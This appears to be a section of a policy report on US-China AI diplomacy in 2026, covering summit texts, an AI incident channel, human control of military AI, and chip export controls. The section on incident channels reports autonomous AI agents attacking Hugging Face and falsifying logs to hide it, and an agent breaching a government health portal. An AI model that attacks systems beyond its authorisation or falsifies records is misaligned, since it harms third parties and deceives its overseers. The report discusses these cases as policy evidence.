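Both governments also said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They used "strategic stability" more loosely than nuclear strategists do, and each meant something different by it. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two accounts of the summit and concluded that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. Liu, who studies China at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity helps two governments open talks, but it becomes a problem when they have to decide whether one of them has broken a promise.

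After the May summit, the American Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that strategic competition was unchanged, while Fudan CGAIG (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. But when news of the planned AI talks came out in July, some other Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks only because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

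### The two texts of September

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's state visit to Washington. They discussed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Both governments then published lists of what Xi and Trump had agreed during the visit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American text. The Chinese text appears in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and, with the foreign ministry's later comments, in Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*.

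| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout; the ministry later said it respected the American term |

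The texts match in substance, which is a better sign than the differing accounts in May, but both lack detail. Neither defines an incident or includes the national security threshold discussed in New York. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what the two sides would tell each other.

China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations and had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Geneva talks were between diplomats and national security officials. Putting trade negotiators in charge means the dialogue is led by ministers who meet often and can make decisions. It also ties the dialogue to the trade truce, so a dispute over soybeans or magnets could interrupt talks about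 runaway AI.

The two governments disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A reporter in Beijing asked Guo whether the new mechanism mainly followed American thinking. According to UDN's *中美AI對話 陸外交部：應堅持發揮聯合國主渠道作用*, Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, has criticised China for not setting out a clear agenda, which leaves the Americans to choose many of the topics.

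Trump had lowered expectations before Xi arrived. He wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Afterwards he said he did not want to merge the two countries' AI programmes, as Lianhe Zaobao also reports, which rules out joint development while he holds that position.

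### Why an accident needs a phone line

The summer's accidents made the incident channel more attractive. In July, during an OpenAI safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) were involved in an attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA describes both incidents and quotes Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, who thinks an agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country would probably trigger a warning.

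If such agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, investigators would have found intruders working from American computers and covering their tracks, as they would expect after an attack by American intelligence. China might have retaliated before anyone in the United States understood what had happened. Tsinghua CISS similarly argues that the Hugging Face attack makes steady communication between the two countries more vital.

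A warning helps only if the other side has reason to believe it, since a government could attack deliberately and blame a runaway agent. Say that Chinese officials at first see an even chance that the intrusion is an attack. Washington reports 90 per cent of real accidents through the channel, and it falsely describes 30 per cent of its attacks as accidents. After a message, the chance of an attack is

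(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%.

If no message comes, the chance of an attack rises to about 88 per cent, because an honest government would probably have called. Suppose instead that Washington learns of accidents in time to report only half of them. A message then lowers the chance only to about 38 per cent, and silence raises it to 58 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that silence can be alarming when both sides normally use a channel, and that a message from a poorly informed government is weak evidence.

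Triolo argues that before the two governments can warn each other, both would need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to handle the reports. The Hugging Face case shows how slow such warnings could be. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ended on 13 July, but the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, so if the target had been Chinese, the US government would have had nothing to report to China for a week.

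The two governments would also have to decide how serious an incident must be before they report it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both leaders should hear quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems. A high threshold would keep trivial reports out of the channel but give the officials running it little practice, while a low one would require each side to reveal embarrassing failures and perhaps what its newest models can do.

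Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods if each side protects the sensitive information it receives. Experience with other channels is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Like the hotline of 1963, an AI channel is easy to set up, but it only helps if both sides answer. At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Those communications may matter more than the AI channel if an accident happens near Taiwan.

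### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met on 19 November, but the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

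Bessent revealed the main result the next day in an interview with CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". But he also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version covers every military decision, while the others cover only major ones. A drone that picked its own target would violate the first version but might be acceptable under the others.

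No written statement from the summit includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions, and Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, so it is weak evidence of a new agreement. Frudd (2026) asked the White House for comment for *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* but had received no reply by publication. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference that day but gave no details.

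Bessent sat beside Trump at the meeting and leads the dialogue, so he was well placed to know what was said, though he also had a reason to present the trip as a success. The two presidents probably said something of this kind to each other. Their understanding is much less firm than the Lima statement, which both governments published and which concerned one well-defined decision. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the new understanding would work.

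The word "involved" could also mean very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. He fears that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approves a target every few seconds is involved in each strike but hardly decides on it. American forces are moving in the same direction. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

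### Chips, copying and global rules

In the same interview, Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He said that Chinese models were dangerous because attackers use them, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

The most important thing the United States has done about Chinese AI is to restrict China's access to chips. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule has since relied mainly on total processing performance, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit has been 4,800 since 2023. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, built the H20 to stay below it, at about 2,400 (148 × 16). Its H200 reaches about 15,800 (989 × 16), more than three times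 the limit.

In December 2025 Trump nevertheless said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy, even with a licence. In November 2026 Bessent reported "a paucity of orders". He said this was because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, Beijing is giving up computing power now to depend less on the United States later. That fits a government preparing for a long rivalry better than one racing to build superintelligence in the next year or two.

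Chinese companies got round the controls by renting chips that stay in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this remote access, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing blame divisions inside the administration and hope Trump will restrain his agencies. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the newspaper that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls".

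The new rule also affects plans for sharing, because rented computing power is the safest form of access for a leader to share. Washington is now withdrawing it from China without offering any conditions China could meet to regain it. American officials have bargained over chip controls, but in return for money and minerals, as in the H200 sales and the 2025 trade truce. They have not offered to relax the controls in exchange for the inspections or limits on dangerous AI that an advocate of restraint would ask for.

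The dispute now also covers models and companies. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) notes that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and that Beijing blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. The accusation includes copying models by distillation, which American companies say has been extensive. This makes safety cooperation harder, because a government that thinks its rival copies everything it sees will hesitate to show that rival how a model behaves in tests.

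At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Trump then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Trump's statements are compatible if he wants a deal with Xi rather than rules written by an international body. That would also explain why China's AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai has little appeal for him. He has not said which regulations he would accept.

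### How far this goes, and what would go further

Most of this conduct is racing, at least on the American side. The United States is trying to extend its lead, slow China and avoid rules that would hold back American companies. Neither government has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, so there is no sign yet of a declared deterrence regime. The two governments have agreed to communicate, and perhaps to observe an unwritten rule about military decisions, but not to limit training, allow inspections or share a laboratory.

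Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He still sees value in talking as a way to understand the risks and build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start by discussing how each country sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home.

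Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) offers some support for modest steps. It reports that a long-running unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University has survived bad periods through "mutual interest, not mutual trust", because both governments saw that AI could make unintended escalation more likely. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wants the two governments' working teams to put existing understandings into practice, a sensible priority because neither side has written much down.

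Agreeing to an incident channel reveals little about what either government wants from AI, because a government determined to win and one hoping for a treaty would both want to avoid an accidental war. A rival learns more from a step that a government determined to win would be unwilling to take.

By that test, putting the Shenzhen understanding in writing would be meaningful, especially if the text listed the decisions that people must make and each side changed its own rules to match. Congress could help by passing two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, which are meant to preserve human judgment and skills in an army that uses AI. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would mean more if it covered tests that work on the newest models, because sharing those is a real sacrifice. The first use of the incident channel would also be informative, particularly if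 a government reported an accident that its rival had not yet noticed.

A trial inspection, or an offer to loosen chip controls in return for verified limits, would be much stronger evidence of a turn towards restraint. It would also be stronger evidence if one government slowed its own companies and the other did not take advantage. Amodei and other American executives have asked for some slowdown, but Trump has shown no wish to require it.

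The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year. The United States is the host and has already asked the group not to govern AI, so common rules are unlikely. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, quoted by Ng, thinks both sides may prefer easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust for harder ones. Beijing's most pressing concern will probably be the chip rule of 16 November. If the two presidents settle that dispute by trading chips for minerals again, they may save the truce without making AI safer.
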